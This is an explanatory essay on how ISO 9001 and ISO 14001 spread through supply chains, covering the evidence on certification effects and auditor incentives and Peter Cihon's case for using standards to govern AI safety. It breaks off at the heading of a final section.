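# The spread of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 through supply chains as a model for AI safety standards

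## What do ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 certify, and how did supplier requirements spread them?

ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 are voluntary international standards for running an organisation. ISO 9001 covers the quality of what the organisation delivers, and ISO 14001 covers its effects on the environment. Both are management-system standards, which set requirements for how an organisation plans, documents, checks and improves its work but leave the results to the organisation, its customers and the law. No general law requires a firm to hold either certificate, yet more than two million are in force, partly because large buyers made certification a condition of winning or keeping a contract (a supplier requirement). Peter Cihon argued in 2019 that international standards could help govern artificial intelligence, and named such customer demands among the ways standards spread.

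### Who writes, who audits, who pays

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization in Geneva, is an association of national standards institutes, whose delegates draft the standards and vote on them. ISO does not certify firms or control the companies that do, and a firm can follow either standard without seeking a certificate. A firm that wants one hires and pays a certification body, whose auditor checks whether the firm's documented procedures meet the standard and whether people follow them. The certificate covers only the sites, services or activities it specifies. Surveillance audits, normally once a year, check that the system is still running, and after three years the firm must pass a full audit to renew the certificate.

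Certification bodies are paid by the firms they audit, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Partly for this reason, a national accreditation body, such as Germany's DAkkS, checks that they are competent and impartial.

To be certified to ISO 9001, a plant that coats steel bolts with zinc must establish what coating each customer wants, plan how it will produce and check that coating, keep its gauges reliable, and record what it did with any batch that failed. The standard does not set the coating's thickness. If a customer orders a thin, cheap coating and the plant delivers exactly that every time, the auditor has no grounds to object. ISO 14001 treats the zinc in the plant's rinse water in much the same way. The plant must identify the discharge, find out which legal limits apply, set its own objectives, take measurements and act on them. The zinc limit comes from the plant's permit,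 and two plants with very different discharges can both hold certificates.

### From British standards to a European rule

Both standards had British forerunners. BS 5750, a quality systems standard published in 1979, was the model for the ISO 9000 series of 1987. BS 7750, on environmental management, came out in 1992, four years before ISO 14001. Until 2000, firms could certify to any of three standards in the quality series (ISO 9001, 9002 and 9003), so most research on those years uses the term "ISO 9000".

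New editions of both standards appeared in 2026, and neither sets technical values such as a coating thickness or a zinc limit. ISO 14001 was published on 15 April. Its revisers aimed to clarify existing requirements and add few new ones, according to *ISO 14001 revision*, a guide by the certification body DNV. ISO 9001 followed on 16 September, with clearer wording and more emphasis on leadership and quality culture, according to Global ACI (2026), the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, which gives certificate holders three years to switch to the new edition.

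As the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, built its single market, makers of regulated goods had to show that their products conformed to common rules. In 1989 the Community's "Global Approach to Testing and Certification" let them use the ISO 9000 quality standard to do this. Neumayer and Perkins (2004), in *Uneven geographies of organizational practice*, call the change a powerful incentive for European firms and their suppliers to certify. Many governments later listed the standard in their own conformity procedures, and a growing number included it in public purchasing guidelines. Public law, as well as private buyers, therefore encouraged the wave of European certification from which the supply-chain account starts.

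### The supply-chain account, step by step

*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (Corbett, 2006) starts from a mostly anecdotal account of how the standard spread. In this account, firms in Europe were the first to seek certification in large numbers, and they then required it of their suppliers, including those abroad. Once the standard had reached another country this way, many firms there that did not export to Europe also adopted it.

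A newly certified German pump maker might tell a Brazilian foundry that it will buy castings only from certified plants. *The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI* (Clougherty and Grajek, 2006) gives reasons that would explain this requirement. The pump maker cannot easily judge from Germany how carefully the foundry works, and a certificate is a cheap signal that the foundry has a documented quality system. The certificate also gives the two firms a common vocabulary for procedures. It saves the pump maker the cost of designing its own quality system for suppliers, and it saves the foundry from having to follow a different system for every customer.

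It is less obvious why certification spread in the last step, from exporters to other firms. ISO 9001 requires a certified firm to evaluate its suppliers, though it does not require them to hold certificates. The foundry therefore has to vet the firms that sell it sand and scrap metal, and asking for a certificate is the easiest way to do it. Auditors and consultants who started out serving exporters will also look for other clients, and a rival foundry may get certified just to avoid looking worse. Only the first of these causes is a supplier requirement passed further up the chain, but all three would add to a national count of certificates in the same way.

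Corbett therefore splits the claim that supply chains contributed to the spread into four requirements, all of which must hold, and tests hypotheses for each using a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. Firm-level data are needed because national totals don't separate exporters from other firms, so they can't reveal several ways the claim could be wrong. European buyers might have pressed only nearby suppliers, exporters elsewhere might have certified no sooner than firms that sold only locally, or the standard might have spread to exporters but no further.

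The findings are consistent with the view that the standards spread globally partly by moving upstream, from buyers to suppliers, though firms may also have certified for other reasons. Corbett suggests that a firm exporting goods to a country may also be importing that country's management practices.

### What the country data add

Neumayer and Perkins use data on 130 countries for 1995–2001 to study why some countries have so many more certificates per head than others. If buyers in heavily certified markets push the standard on to their suppliers, countries that sell a lot to those markets should have more certificates. Neumayer and Perkins treat the EU and Japan as the heavily certified markets.

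Their tool is a regression with a lagged term. In plain words, it predicts a country's certificates this year from two kinds of information: how many certificates the country had last year, and what its trade, foreign investment, schools, industry and so on look like now. Last year's number is the lagged term. It belongs there because a country with many certificates will probably have many next year whatever happens to its exports, and without it the regression would credit exports with growth that was already under way. With the estimates for all countries filled in, the part that matters here is:

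ln(certificates per head, this year) = 0.729 × ln(certificates per head, last year) + 1.223 × (exports to the EU and Japan ÷ GDP) + 0.039 × ln(stock of foreign investment ÷ GDP) + other terms

The natural logarithm, ln, turns the coefficients into proportional changes. If a country with 100 certificates per million people increases its exports to the EU and Japan by ten percentage points of GDP, the first-year effect is 1.223 × 0.10, or about 0.122. That corresponds to a 13% increase, from 100 certificates per million people to 113. Some of that gain carries over through the lagged term. If the export share stays at its new level, the country has about 24% more certificates in the second year than it would otherwise have had, and 32% more in the third. The gap levels off at about 57%, since 0.122 ÷ (1 − 0.729) is 0.45 on the log scale.

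A ten-point rise in the export share is large, though. One standard deviation in the sample is six points, and a rise of that size gives roughly 8% in the first year and 31% in the long run.

Foreign investment has a much smaller effect than exports. Doubling the stock of foreign investment relative to GDP is associated with about 3% more certificates in the first year and about 10% more in the long run. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and it just misses that level when the sample is limited to developing countries. In that sample, the export coefficient rises from 1.223 to 1.593. This is what one would expect if the demands of European and Japanese buyers affect distant suppliers most, but the two estimates are too imprecise for the difference to be strong evidence of this.

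The long-run figures are the least reliable of these numbers because they depend entirely on the lagged term. Neumayer and Perkins read its coefficient, which is clearly below one, as a sign that adoption was more than a bandwagon effect. But a certificate normally runs for three years, so most of last year's certificates are counted again this year even if no one imitated anyone. The coefficient therefore combines this carryover with any actual imitation.

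The equation also has no separate term for each country, so the export coefficient may include the effects of lasting, unmeasured country traits, such as nearness to Europe.

Causation may also run the other way, with certificates increasing a country's exports to Europe. Clougherty and Grajek used data that OECD countries reported for 1995–2002 and found that the spread of ISO 9000 in developing countries raised their exports and attracted foreign investment. They found no such effect in developed countries. This possibility casts more doubt on the size of the coefficient than on the supply-chain explanation, since certificates might win export orders partly because foreign buyers ask for them.

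### Imitation, professional norms and plain profit

Trade also spreads information and fashions, so this evidence doesn't show that buyers required certification. Neumayer and Perkins acknowledge that their estimates provide little evidence about the mechanism. They suspect compulsion, mainly because many surveys of certified firms had found "customer requirements" and "market access" among the leading motives.

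In a 1983 article, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell distinguished three pressures that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from someone with power over the firm, such as a regulator or a big customer. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professionals who define good practice, in this case quality managers and consultants. A supplier requirement is a clear case of coercive pressure, and the supply-chain account largely leaves out the other two.

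Guler, Guillén and MacPherson (2002), in *Global competition, institutions, and the diffusion of organizational practices*, applied this theory to certificate counts for 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. Countries with close trade ties had similar numbers of certificates, and so did countries that traded similar products. The second pattern suggests a rival explanation, imitation among competitors, because two countries that both export car parts compete even if they don't trade with each other. It does not prove imitation, because competing exporters often sell to the same customers, and a German carmaker that asked suppliers in both countries for certification would produce the same pattern.

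The study also found more certificates where inward investment and government consumption were higher. But Neumayer and Perkins found no effect of government involvement in the economy, which they measured with a broader index and across more countries.

Expected profit also helps explain the spread. Neumayer and Perkins find that certificates are more common where manufacturing is a larger share of the economy, more young people attend secondary school, regulation weighs less on business and productivity is *lower*. They argue that firms in such places can expect to gain more from the standard or find it cheaper to put in place. If so, some firms facing a buyer's demand were already half inclined to certify, while for others certification was only a cost. The number of certificates doesn't measure what firms in the second group did with them, including whether anyone used the procedures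 in daily work.

### Does the account cover ISO 14001?

Most of this evidence concerns the quality standard. *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certification* (Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett, 2007) models the spread of both the quality and environmental standards, using yearly data on 56 countries over nine years. The model allows certification in one country to respond to certification in others, and the strength of that link can depend on geography, trade or cultural similarity. The paper compares these possible links to see which best explains the pattern of certification.

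For each standard, models that allowed for influence between countries fit the data better and made better predictions. Geography and bilateral trade best explained the spread of ISO 9000, while geography and cultural similarity best explained the spread of ISO 14000, the environmental series.

So the trade account, fairly well supported for quality, does not simply carry over to the environment. There is a plausible reason. A bad casting breaks the German firm's pump, whereas the foundry's waste water never reaches Germany. The buyer has a direct interest in the supplier's quality system and, unless someone else leans on the buyer, a weaker one in its environmental system. (Cihon's later distinction between standards that firms adopt for their own benefit and standards that need outside pressure turns on much the same point.)

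The result is still compatible with considerable pressure on suppliers to adopt ISO 14001. It concerns the *main* link between countries, so trade may have played a smaller part. Requirements between firms in the same country do not appear as trade between countries, and some very large buyers, especially carmakers, did require ISO 14001 from their suppliers. Neumayer and Perkins also cite their own earlier work, which found more ISO 14001 certificates in countries with more foreign investment. The comparison does, however, rule out treating the two standards as a single precedent.

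ISO 14001 also spread faster than ISO 9001, perhaps partly because firms with an ISO 9001 system already had document control, internal audits and an auditor they knew. Both standards spread faster in countries that adopted them late.

### How many certificates there are

At the end of 2001 there were 510,616 ISO 9000 certificates, 53% of them in Europe. Britain had the most, with 66,760, followed by China with 57,783. ISO 14001 certificates rose from 1,491 in 1996 to 36,464 in 2001, according to the German environment agency's chart *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (Umweltbundesamt, 2025). The figures below for later years come from the ISO Survey, the yearly count of certificates, as reported in ISO's own data for 2022 and in *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary by the certification body GlobalSTD.

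| Year | ISO 9001 | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 510,616 | 36,464 |
| 2022 | 1,265,216 | 528,903 |
| 2023 (Chinese data missing) | 837,978 | 300,410 |
| 2024 | 1,474,118 | 676,232 |
| of which China, 2024 | 651,851 | 381,019 |

China's accreditation body did not take part in the 2023 ISO Survey, as the Umweltbundesamt notes. Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number* attributes that year's apparent 33.8% fall in ISO 9001 certificates worldwide to this gap. The 76% rebound in 2024 is not real growth either, because the 2024 totals include China again. Without China, those totals are 822,267 certificates for ISO 9001 and 295,213 for ISO 14001, each about 2% below the 2023 figure. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) announces the release of the 2025 edition, which covers certificates valid on 31 December 2025.

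Small changes in these numbers are unreliable. The survey leaves out certificates from unaccredited bodies, and its method changed in 2018, so earlier and later figures aren't directly comparable. The 2024 figures draw on a global database that German certification bodies don't have to contribute to. DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns them that publishing there may breach accreditation law. One certificate can also cover several sites, so the 1,474,118 ISO 9001 certificates in 2024 covered 2,321,640 sites.

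The shift towards China is too large for such quirks to explain. China's share of ISO 9001 certificates rose from 11% in 2001 to 44% in 2024, and it accounted for roughly three-fifths of the growth in between. It held 56% of ISO 14001 certificates in 2024. From 2001 to 2024, the number of ISO 9001 certificates in the United States fell from 37,026 to 28,783. The studies of how the standards spread had all appeared by 2007 and describe a period when Europe held most of the certificates. Foreign buyers may have driven the growth in China too, but domestic customers or government policy could equally have done so, and these studies cannot show which did.

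## What did suppliers do when customers demanded certification?

Suppliers whose customers demanded certification had to decide whether to get certified, whether to ask the same of their own suppliers, and whether to change how they worked. A supplier can get certified without changing how it works, or clean up its plant without buying a certificate. The North American car industry is the best place to start because its largest buyers set public deadlines.

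### The carmakers' deadlines

On 21 September 1999 Ford announced that each of its suppliers had to have one factory certified to ISO 14001 by the end of 2001, and every factory that shipped to Ford certified by 1 July 2003. Ford had already certified its own 140 plants in 26 countries, according to its announcement in The Auto Channel (1999). General Motors (GM) announced a similar requirement hours later. Each company expected its requirement to affect about 5,000 suppliers, Quality Digest reported.

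Other carmakers set their own terms. WardsAuto's *Toyota prods suppliers to be green* describes Toyota's terms, and NMFRC, an information centre for metal finishers, reproduced GM's terms. *ISO 14001 industry mandates*, a list by PJR, a company that sells certification, gives the dates for Chrysler and Honda. Delmas and Montiel's *The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain* (2007), the main study of how suppliers responded, gives Nissan's dates.

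| Carmaker | Deadline | What suppliers had to have |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | End of 2001; 1 July 2003 | Certificate for one site, then for all sites shipping to Ford |
| General Motors | 31 December 2002 | A system meeting ISO 14001 or the EU's equivalent, EMAS; outside confirmation preferred |
| Chrysler | 31 January 2003 | A certified system, for direct suppliers |
| Toyota (North America) | End of 2003 | A system conforming to ISO 14001 |
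| Honda of America | 2001 | Certificate (a request) |
| Nissan | March 2003 | An environmental management system, with help towards certification by 2005 |

If a supplier didn't want an outside audit, GM would accept an affidavit from one of the supplier's own executives. Some plants could therefore satisfy GM without appearing in a register of certificates.

Ford had the clearest penalty. A supplier that missed the deadline lost its "Q1" (preferred) status. Ford could keep buying from it, but the supplier risked losing current orders and the chance to win new ones. An industry association also wrote to suppliers on behalf of Ford, GM and DaimlerChrysler, the "Big Three", to remind them of the deadline.

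### About a quarter certified in time

Delmas and Montiel matched a directory of car-parts plants in the United States, Canada and Mexico against a register of ISO 14001 certificates. They kept the 3,152 plants that sold directly to carmakers, since the requirement applied only to those. By June 2003, 861 of them (27%) held a certificate.

The timing suggests the deadlines had some effect. Among the American plants, 4.8% held certificates in 2000 and 8.5% in 2001. The share then jumped to 20.5% in 2002 and reached 27.4% by June 2003, but most plants did not get certified by the deadline.

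More surprisingly, plants that sold to the Big Three were not significantly more likely to certify than plants that didn't. But every plant in the sample sold to some carmaker, and many of those without a Big Three customer were presumably supplying Toyota, Nissan or Honda, which were making demands of their own. The comparison therefore has no group free of pressure, and it can't show that the mandate had no effect. Plants with a larger share of customers outside the car industry were less likely to certify, which fits the idea that pressure worked best on the suppliers most dependent on carmakers.

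Delmas and Montiel tested that idea against a rival. A plant that stamps parts for one particular car model has specialised assets, meaning equipment and skills that are worth much less in any other use. Such a plant depends on the carmaker, so it should comply. But the carmaker already knows a close supplier well and learns little from a certificate, so the plant's managers might feel safe without one. The results supported the first prediction. For 2002, their model gives a 30% probability of certification for plants making customised assemblies and 23% for the rest.

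Age made a bigger difference. Plants whose parent company was no more than six years old had a 44% probability, compared with 25% for plants with older parents. A new company has no track record to show a carmaker, and a certificate is one of the few credentials it can get quickly. Older firms may also be slower to change their routines.

Japanese-owned plants were also more likely to certify, probably because their parent companies were used to certifying in Japan. Japan had 13,416 ISO 14001 certificates at the end of 2003, while the much larger United States had 3,553. Plants that had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public US register of emissions, were more likely to certify too. Regulators and campaigners can see what those plants release, which gives the plants more reason to show good intentions. *Greening the Supply Chain* (Delmas and Montiel, 2010), the published version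 of the study, adds certain more distant suppliers to the groups more likely to certify.

The probability of certifying was 66% for a young, Japanese-owned maker of assemblies that already had a quality certificate and reported toxic releases, compared with 14% for a plant with the opposite traits.

By comparison, 62% of the plants by then held QS 9000, the Big Three's extended version of the ISO 9000 quality standard. Suppliers had had longer to adopt QS 9000, which dated from 1994. The carmakers had also punished suppliers who failed to certify for quality, whereas Delmas and Montiel suspect that the threats over ISO 14001 were not credible enough. Certification was also expensive. The estimates they cite range from under $50,000 for a small firm to more than $200,000 for a large one, before the cost of any changes to the plant.

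Some suppliers became certified later. Ford's *Environmental Performance*, part of its reporting for 2007–08, states that 100% of its preferred production suppliers were certified by 2006. That number is partly true by definition, because a supplier without a certificate could no longer be preferred. Still, it suggests that the 2003 figure understates what Ford eventually achieved, at least among the suppliers that wanted to keep its business.

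### Did they pass the demand on?

The supply-chain account depends on certified suppliers putting pressure on their own suppliers. The carmakers didn't insist on this. They required certification only from their direct suppliers, and Ford merely encouraged those firms to set similar requirements further up the chain.

Some evidence that suppliers passed environmental demands on to their own suppliers comes from Spain. González, Sarkis and Adenso Diaz (2008), in *Environmental management system certification and its influence on corporate practices*, report 157 face-to-face interviews with managers of car-parts companies. Firms certified to ISO 14001 or EMAS made more environmental demands on their suppliers than uncertified firms did. Larger firms also demanded more, but whether a firm imported or exported made little difference.

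This pattern would be expected if demands travel upstream, but interviews at a single point in time can't show that the certificate came first. A company might both get certified and press its suppliers because it cares about pollution. "Environmental demands" also covers more than certification. A firm that asks its paint supplier to drop a toxic solvent is passing on a demand, arguably a more useful one, without increasing the number of certificates.

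### A certificate in the drawer

A supplier can hold a certificate without using the required procedures in its daily work. Researchers call this symbolic implementation, as opposed to substantive implementation, in which people follow the procedures. A plant that coats bolts with zinc might write a manual, tidy its records in the week before each audit, and otherwise carry on as before.

Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed 172 suppliers in China with ISO 9000 certificates to find out what affected how seriously they implemented the standard (*Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, 2006). They relied on the firms' own reports of whether they continually followed its requirements. Suppliers implemented the standard more substantively when their customers cared about implementation, monitored it and were likely to punish lapses. When customers were satisfied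 with the certificate itself, suppliers had less reason to do more.

The firms probably described themselves too favorably in their self-reports, which makes it more striking that the differences showed up at all. The finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to govern through supplier requirements. Buyers like certificates because they save the trouble of inspecting suppliers, but if Christmann and Taylor are right, a buyer who stops checking removes much of the supplier's reason to use the procedures.

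### Better firms may certify first

If certified plants pollute less than uncertified ones, certification may have improved them, or well-run plants may have found certification cheap and signed up early. The second explanation is a selection effect, which can produce a large gap between the groups even if certification changes nothing.

Selection can also favor plants in trouble with regulators, because they have more to gain from a green credential. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), found a mixture of both patterns among American plants. Those with a middling record of legal compliance were more likely to join ISO 14001 than those with a spotless or a terrible one. Comparing the averages of certified and uncertified plants could therefore overstate or understate the effect of certification.

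Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 plants regulated under US clean-air law, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. For each plant, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 during which regulators listed it as out of compliance. To account for selection into certification, they first estimated how likely each plant was to certify, given its size, emissions, inspections, past compliance and state policies. They then estimated the effect of certification on later compliance, correcting for unmeasured factors that might affect both certification and compliance.

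The estimated effect is −0.0768, or about 1.8 fewer months out of compliance over a 24-month period. This is a large effect, since the average plant was out of compliance for about 2.7 months. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a reduction of about a week to one of nearly three and a half months.

The strength of this evidence depends on how Potoski and Prakash correct for unmeasured factors. They assume that a plant's earlier emissions affect its compliance only by making it more likely to certify, because US air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting rather than quantities of pollution. This is plausible but uncertain, since a plant with more emissions may have more equipment that can break a rule. The result holds when they drop the assumption, but the correction then depends on the statistical distribution they assume for the unmeasured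 factors. They also count a plant that certified during 2001 as certified for the whole two years, which makes the timing less precise.

### Early and late adopters

Gray, Anand and Roth (2015), in *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance*, studied American medical device makers, whose plants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects for compliance with required manufacturing processes. These inspections are a good test because the inspectors work for the government and check something close to what the quality standard is supposed to improve. Gray and colleagues matched each certified plant with a similar uncertified one and followed both over time.

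Plants that certified early in the standard's spread did significantly better in inspections than the plants they were matched with. The difference was smaller for plants that certified late. Compliance also got worse over time after certification.

The gap between early and late adopters has several possible causes. Early adopters may have wanted better processes, while late ones may have wanted to keep a customer. Auditors may have become less strict as certification turned into a mass business. Or the uncertified plants may have caught up by copying good practice. Matching can't separate these explanations, because it only evens out traits that researchers can observe, and motive isn't one of them. If motive is the main reason, early results are a poor guide to what a mandate will do, because a mandate mostly brings in firms that would not have certified on their own.

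A burst of effort before the first audit, followed by a slow return to old habits, fits the later decline better than selection alone. If the certified plants had simply been permanently better, their lead should have lasted.

### Two decades of mixed results on pollution

*Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025), a study of ISO 14001's environmental effects, also reviews 16 earlier studies that used measured outcomes rather than managers' opinions. Eight favour the standard, six find no significant effect, one finds a reduction in one water pollutant but not another, and one finds that certification worsened energy efficiency.

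Counting studies this way gives too much weight to weak ones. Four of the six null results come from simple comparisons of 72 to 126 firms or plants, which could easily miss a real effect. One favourable study reports that 75% of 264 certified plants cut their toxic emissions, but it has no uncertified plants for comparison. The three largest studies produced different results. Among 7,899 American plants, King and colleagues found no significant link between certification and superior performance. In a companion analysis of their 3,709 plants, Potoski and Prakash found larger emission cuts at certified ones. The harmful effect on energy efficiency comes from a study of 2,690 plants in South Korea.

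The 2025 study follows 512 multinational companies outside the service sector from 2013 to 2022. It relates each company's energy use and emissions to how widely the company had adopted ISO 14001, controlling for the previous year's performance and for lasting differences between companies. Wider adoption was associated with less energy per unit of output, lower greenhouse-gas emissions per unit of energy and more use of renewables. It was not associated with cleaner use of fossil fuels, so the lower emissions appear to come from switching to renewables.

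This is better evidence than most of what came before, but it concerns big companies that often set requirements for others. A small foundry that certifies because a customer told it to may behave differently. ESG News' *ISO Sets New Global Standard for Environmental Performance* reported in 2026 that wider use of ISO 14001 is also associated with lower emissions as economies grow. The head of the Standards Council of Canada welcomed this as confirmation of the value of standards, but the council is hardly neutral, and the association has the same selection problem on a larger scale.

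### What a certificate can do without changing anything

Some economists would say this overlooks much of the point of certification. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that employers could use college degrees to identify able applicants even if college taught them nothing, as long as able people found degrees easier to get. Customers could use certificates to identify capable suppliers in the same way.

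Suppose a careful supplier can get certified for $50,000 because it already keeps good records, while a careless one would have to spend $150,000. If the certificate brings in $100,000 of extra profit, only the careful supplier will get certified. The buyer can then tell the two apart, although neither has changed how it works.

Ann Terlaak and Andrew King tested this view in *The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), using an 11-year panel of American manufacturing plants. Plants grew faster after they certified, and improvements in their operations did not explain the faster growth. The effect seemed greater where buyers had more trouble finding out about suppliers. One would expect both findings if the certificate mainly informed customers.

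Strictly requiring suppliers to certify can destroy this information. If the contract is worth $500,000 in profit, the careless supplier will pay its $150,000 too, and the buyer again can't tell careful suppliers from careless ones. Potoski and Prakash make the related point that membership in what they call green clubs no longer distinguishes anyone once everyone is a member.

A quality certificate can be worth having as a signal alone, but an environmental certificate protects third parties only if it changes what firms do or which firms get the work. People living downstream of a foundry gain nothing from a certificate that leaves its waste water as it was, unless buyers move their orders from dirty foundries to clean ones. That requires buyers to care about the river and the certificate to identify the cleaner plants. Delmas and Montiel describe ISO 14001 as a signal of commitment to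 improve rather than of improved performance, and the null result from 7,899 plants gives little reason to think it reliably identifies the cleaner ones.

### Do auditors go easy on the firms that pay them?

The better compliance that Potoski and Prakash found and the early advantage in FDA inspections are both evidence that audits are not all worthless, even though auditors depend on the firms that pay them. If they were, certificates should have no effect on conduct beyond selection. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that outside audits discourage deliberate violations while the management system catches accidental ones, but they have no direct evidence of either. All nine American regulators they interviewed took the standard seriously as a sign of some commitment. One called it the "gold standard" among such systems but added that very few regulators would wave a certified plant through.

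Other evidence supports the charge. Compliance at the medical-device plants slipped after certification, during years when auditors should have been returning for regular checks. Potoski and Prakash's figures also hint that managers had little to fear from auditors. About half the plants were in states that gave firms some legal protection for violations uncovered in their own audits. If managers had expected certification to expose serious problems, plants in those states should have been more likely to certify, but there was no detectable difference. Perhaps auditors seldom found much, or managers trusted them to keep what they found private.

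The most direct test comes from pollution audits required by law in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants also hired and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Leniency is harder to prove when auditors check a management system than when they measure emissions. But the conflict of interest is the same, and the experiment suggests that much of the problem can be fixed by changing who chooses and pays the auditor and by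 having someone check the auditor's work.

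## Why did Peter Cihon propose standards as a way to govern AI?

Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that the institutions behind ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 could also spread safety rules for AI. Cihon was then a research affiliate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote mainly for AI researchers and labs, few of whom took part in standards work. Cihon reasoned that AI development needs international coordination, that existing standards bodies can get experts to agree on rules, and that other institutions can then spread and enforce those rules.

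### Why AI would need international rules

Cihon feared that governments would compete to attract AI companies by regulating them lightly, in a race to the bottom whose results could range from biased systems to threats to human survival. Cihon conceded in a footnote that such races are rare in practice, because policies and corporate investments are slow to move. Cihon expected them to move faster in AI because the stakes are so high, but this is a guess. There is a case for coordination even without such a race, because a lab in one country can harm people in another.

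Common standards would spread safer practices, and Cihon hoped they would also build trust. A lab that publicly commits to a known standard tells rivals something about how the lab works without publishing its research. Modest early agreements can also make later ones easier. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was only a framework, but it led to the Montreal Protocol, which countries adopted and enforced worldwide.

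Standards also tend to make an industry more efficient, which some people who worry about AI would see as a drawback, since faster progress leaves less time for caution. Cihon answers that standards can contain safety rules and make developers less suspicious of each other, but he doesn't try to show that these benefits would outweigh the faster progress.

### Why Cihon trusted standards bodies

Two organisations were already writing AI standards in 2019: SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and IEEE, the engineers' association responsible for the Wi-Fi standard. IEEE was further along, but Cihon thought SC 42 would probably matter more in the long run because governments write ISO standards into their regulations. He could find no regulation that did the same with IEEE standards.

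Members of standards bodies have to defend their proposals on technical grounds. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, so a small change is often enough to settle a dispute. The experts also draft the rules themselves, whereas a legislature may hear their testimony and ignore it. This process suited AI, where people disagreed about which safety methods were ready to become rules.

Technical argument doesn't keep commercial interests out of standards-setting, however. Cihon describes how Microsoft turned its Open XML document format into an ISO standard by placing its experts on several national committees. He sees this as showing what one motivated organisation can do, but it is equally a reason to worry about which organisations take part. Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and no leading AI organisation sat on the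 British one.

Cihon therefore recommended that labs learn how standards bodies work and join them. Or they could develop a standard elsewhere and then hand it to ISO and IEC, as the owners of the C programming language and the PDF format had done.

### Who gains when a firm follows a standard?

Cihon sorts standards by whether firms have their own reasons to follow them and by whether the standards govern a product or a way of working.

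| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network standard** | Wi-Fi protocols; shipping-container dimensions | ISO 9001; ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) |
| **Enforced standard** | Forest Stewardship Council label for paper; the EU's CE mark | ISO 14001; ISO 26262 (safety systems in road vehicles) |

A firm adopts a network standard because others use it. A phone is worth more if it can call other makers' phones, and a foundry with an ISO 9001 system can deal more easily with customers abroad. An enforced standard limits harm to people outside the firm, such as those living downstream of the foundry, so someone else has to give the firm a reason to adopt it.

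Safety standards for AI mostly resemble ISO 14001 in this respect. Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to run a safety check that costs 3. Each check lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt both labs, which is worth 2 to each of them. If both run the check, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, it ends up with 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab does better by skipping the check whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 1.

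If customers pay 2 extra to any lab with a certificate, checking is worth 1 to a lab when the other skips and 3 when the other checks. Skipping is worth 0 and 2 in those cases, so both labs check. This only works if the certificate is accurate. A lab that can get one without running the check collects the extra 2 and saves the 3 it would have spent on it.

The two types are harder to separate than the table suggests. Cihon classes ISO 9001 as a network standard, yet it spread partly through pressure from buyers. He also classes an IEEE standard on reducing algorithmic bias as a network standard, although the people rejected by a biased hiring system neither buy nor sell it. If that standard belongs to the other type, fewer of the AI standards under development in 2019 would have spread on their own than Cihon's chart implies.

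### The routes of spread

Supplier requirements are one of several routes, and Cihon gives them less space than trade rules. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. If a country's rules for medical AI departed from an ISO standard without good reason, another member could challenge them.

Cihon acknowledges that this tool is limited. The agreement doesn't oblige a country to regulate, and it allows exceptions for urgent problems of safety or national security. Members have resolved few disputes under it. It covers products and the processes for making them, but not fundamental research, and scholars disagree about whether it applies to purely digital goods.

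National regulation can spread a standard beyond one country. A multinational that must meet a standard in one large market may find it cheaper to follow it everywhere. It then has a reason to lobby other governments for similar laws, so that local competitors face the same costs. DuPont, for example, pushed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States restricted them.

Governments can also require their suppliers to meet standards. Public buyers in the EU must draw on European or international standards where they exist. At the US Department of Defense, a project manager can name a standard in the request for bids, write it into the contract and use it to judge whether the contractor has complied.

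Cihon treats multinationals' demands on contractors as the private version of the same thing. A company may want its suppliers' work to fit together, which favours network standards, or its customers may want assurances about safety or the environment, which favours enforced standards. Finally, a firm that follows a recognised standard may find it easier to defend itself in court and may pay lower insurance premiums. The support for this last route is thin, consisting of a master's thesis on cybersecurity certification that Cihon co-wrote and a legal scholar's proposal to reduce the liability of certified AI.

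Cihon says that researchers had done little work on how standards spread in practice, which understates the existing literature. Cihon's own footnotes cite the 85-country study of ISO 9000 by Guler, Guillén and MacPherson and an article by Prakash and Potoski on trade and ISO 14001, and other studies of both standards had been out for more than a decade. But Cihon also asks for research on how well the routes by which standards spread perform relative to each other, which was missing. The earlier studies don't compare how much a trade rule, a procurement clause, a buyer's demand and an insurance discount each contribute.

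### What ISO 14001 was meant to prove

ISO 14001 is Cihon's main evidence that firms will pay for a standard that mostly benefits other people. In 2017 it had over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, and certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Middling firms that didn't compete on being green had also adopted it.

These figures show that an enforced standard can spread and that firms will spend money on it, but not that it reduced pollution. Studies of certified plants have found mixed results on that. Cihon says that ISO 14001 has not solved larger environmental problems and warns readers to expect a similarly partial success in AI. In a short summary of the report that July, Cihon called standards a first step.

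### Where the market runs out

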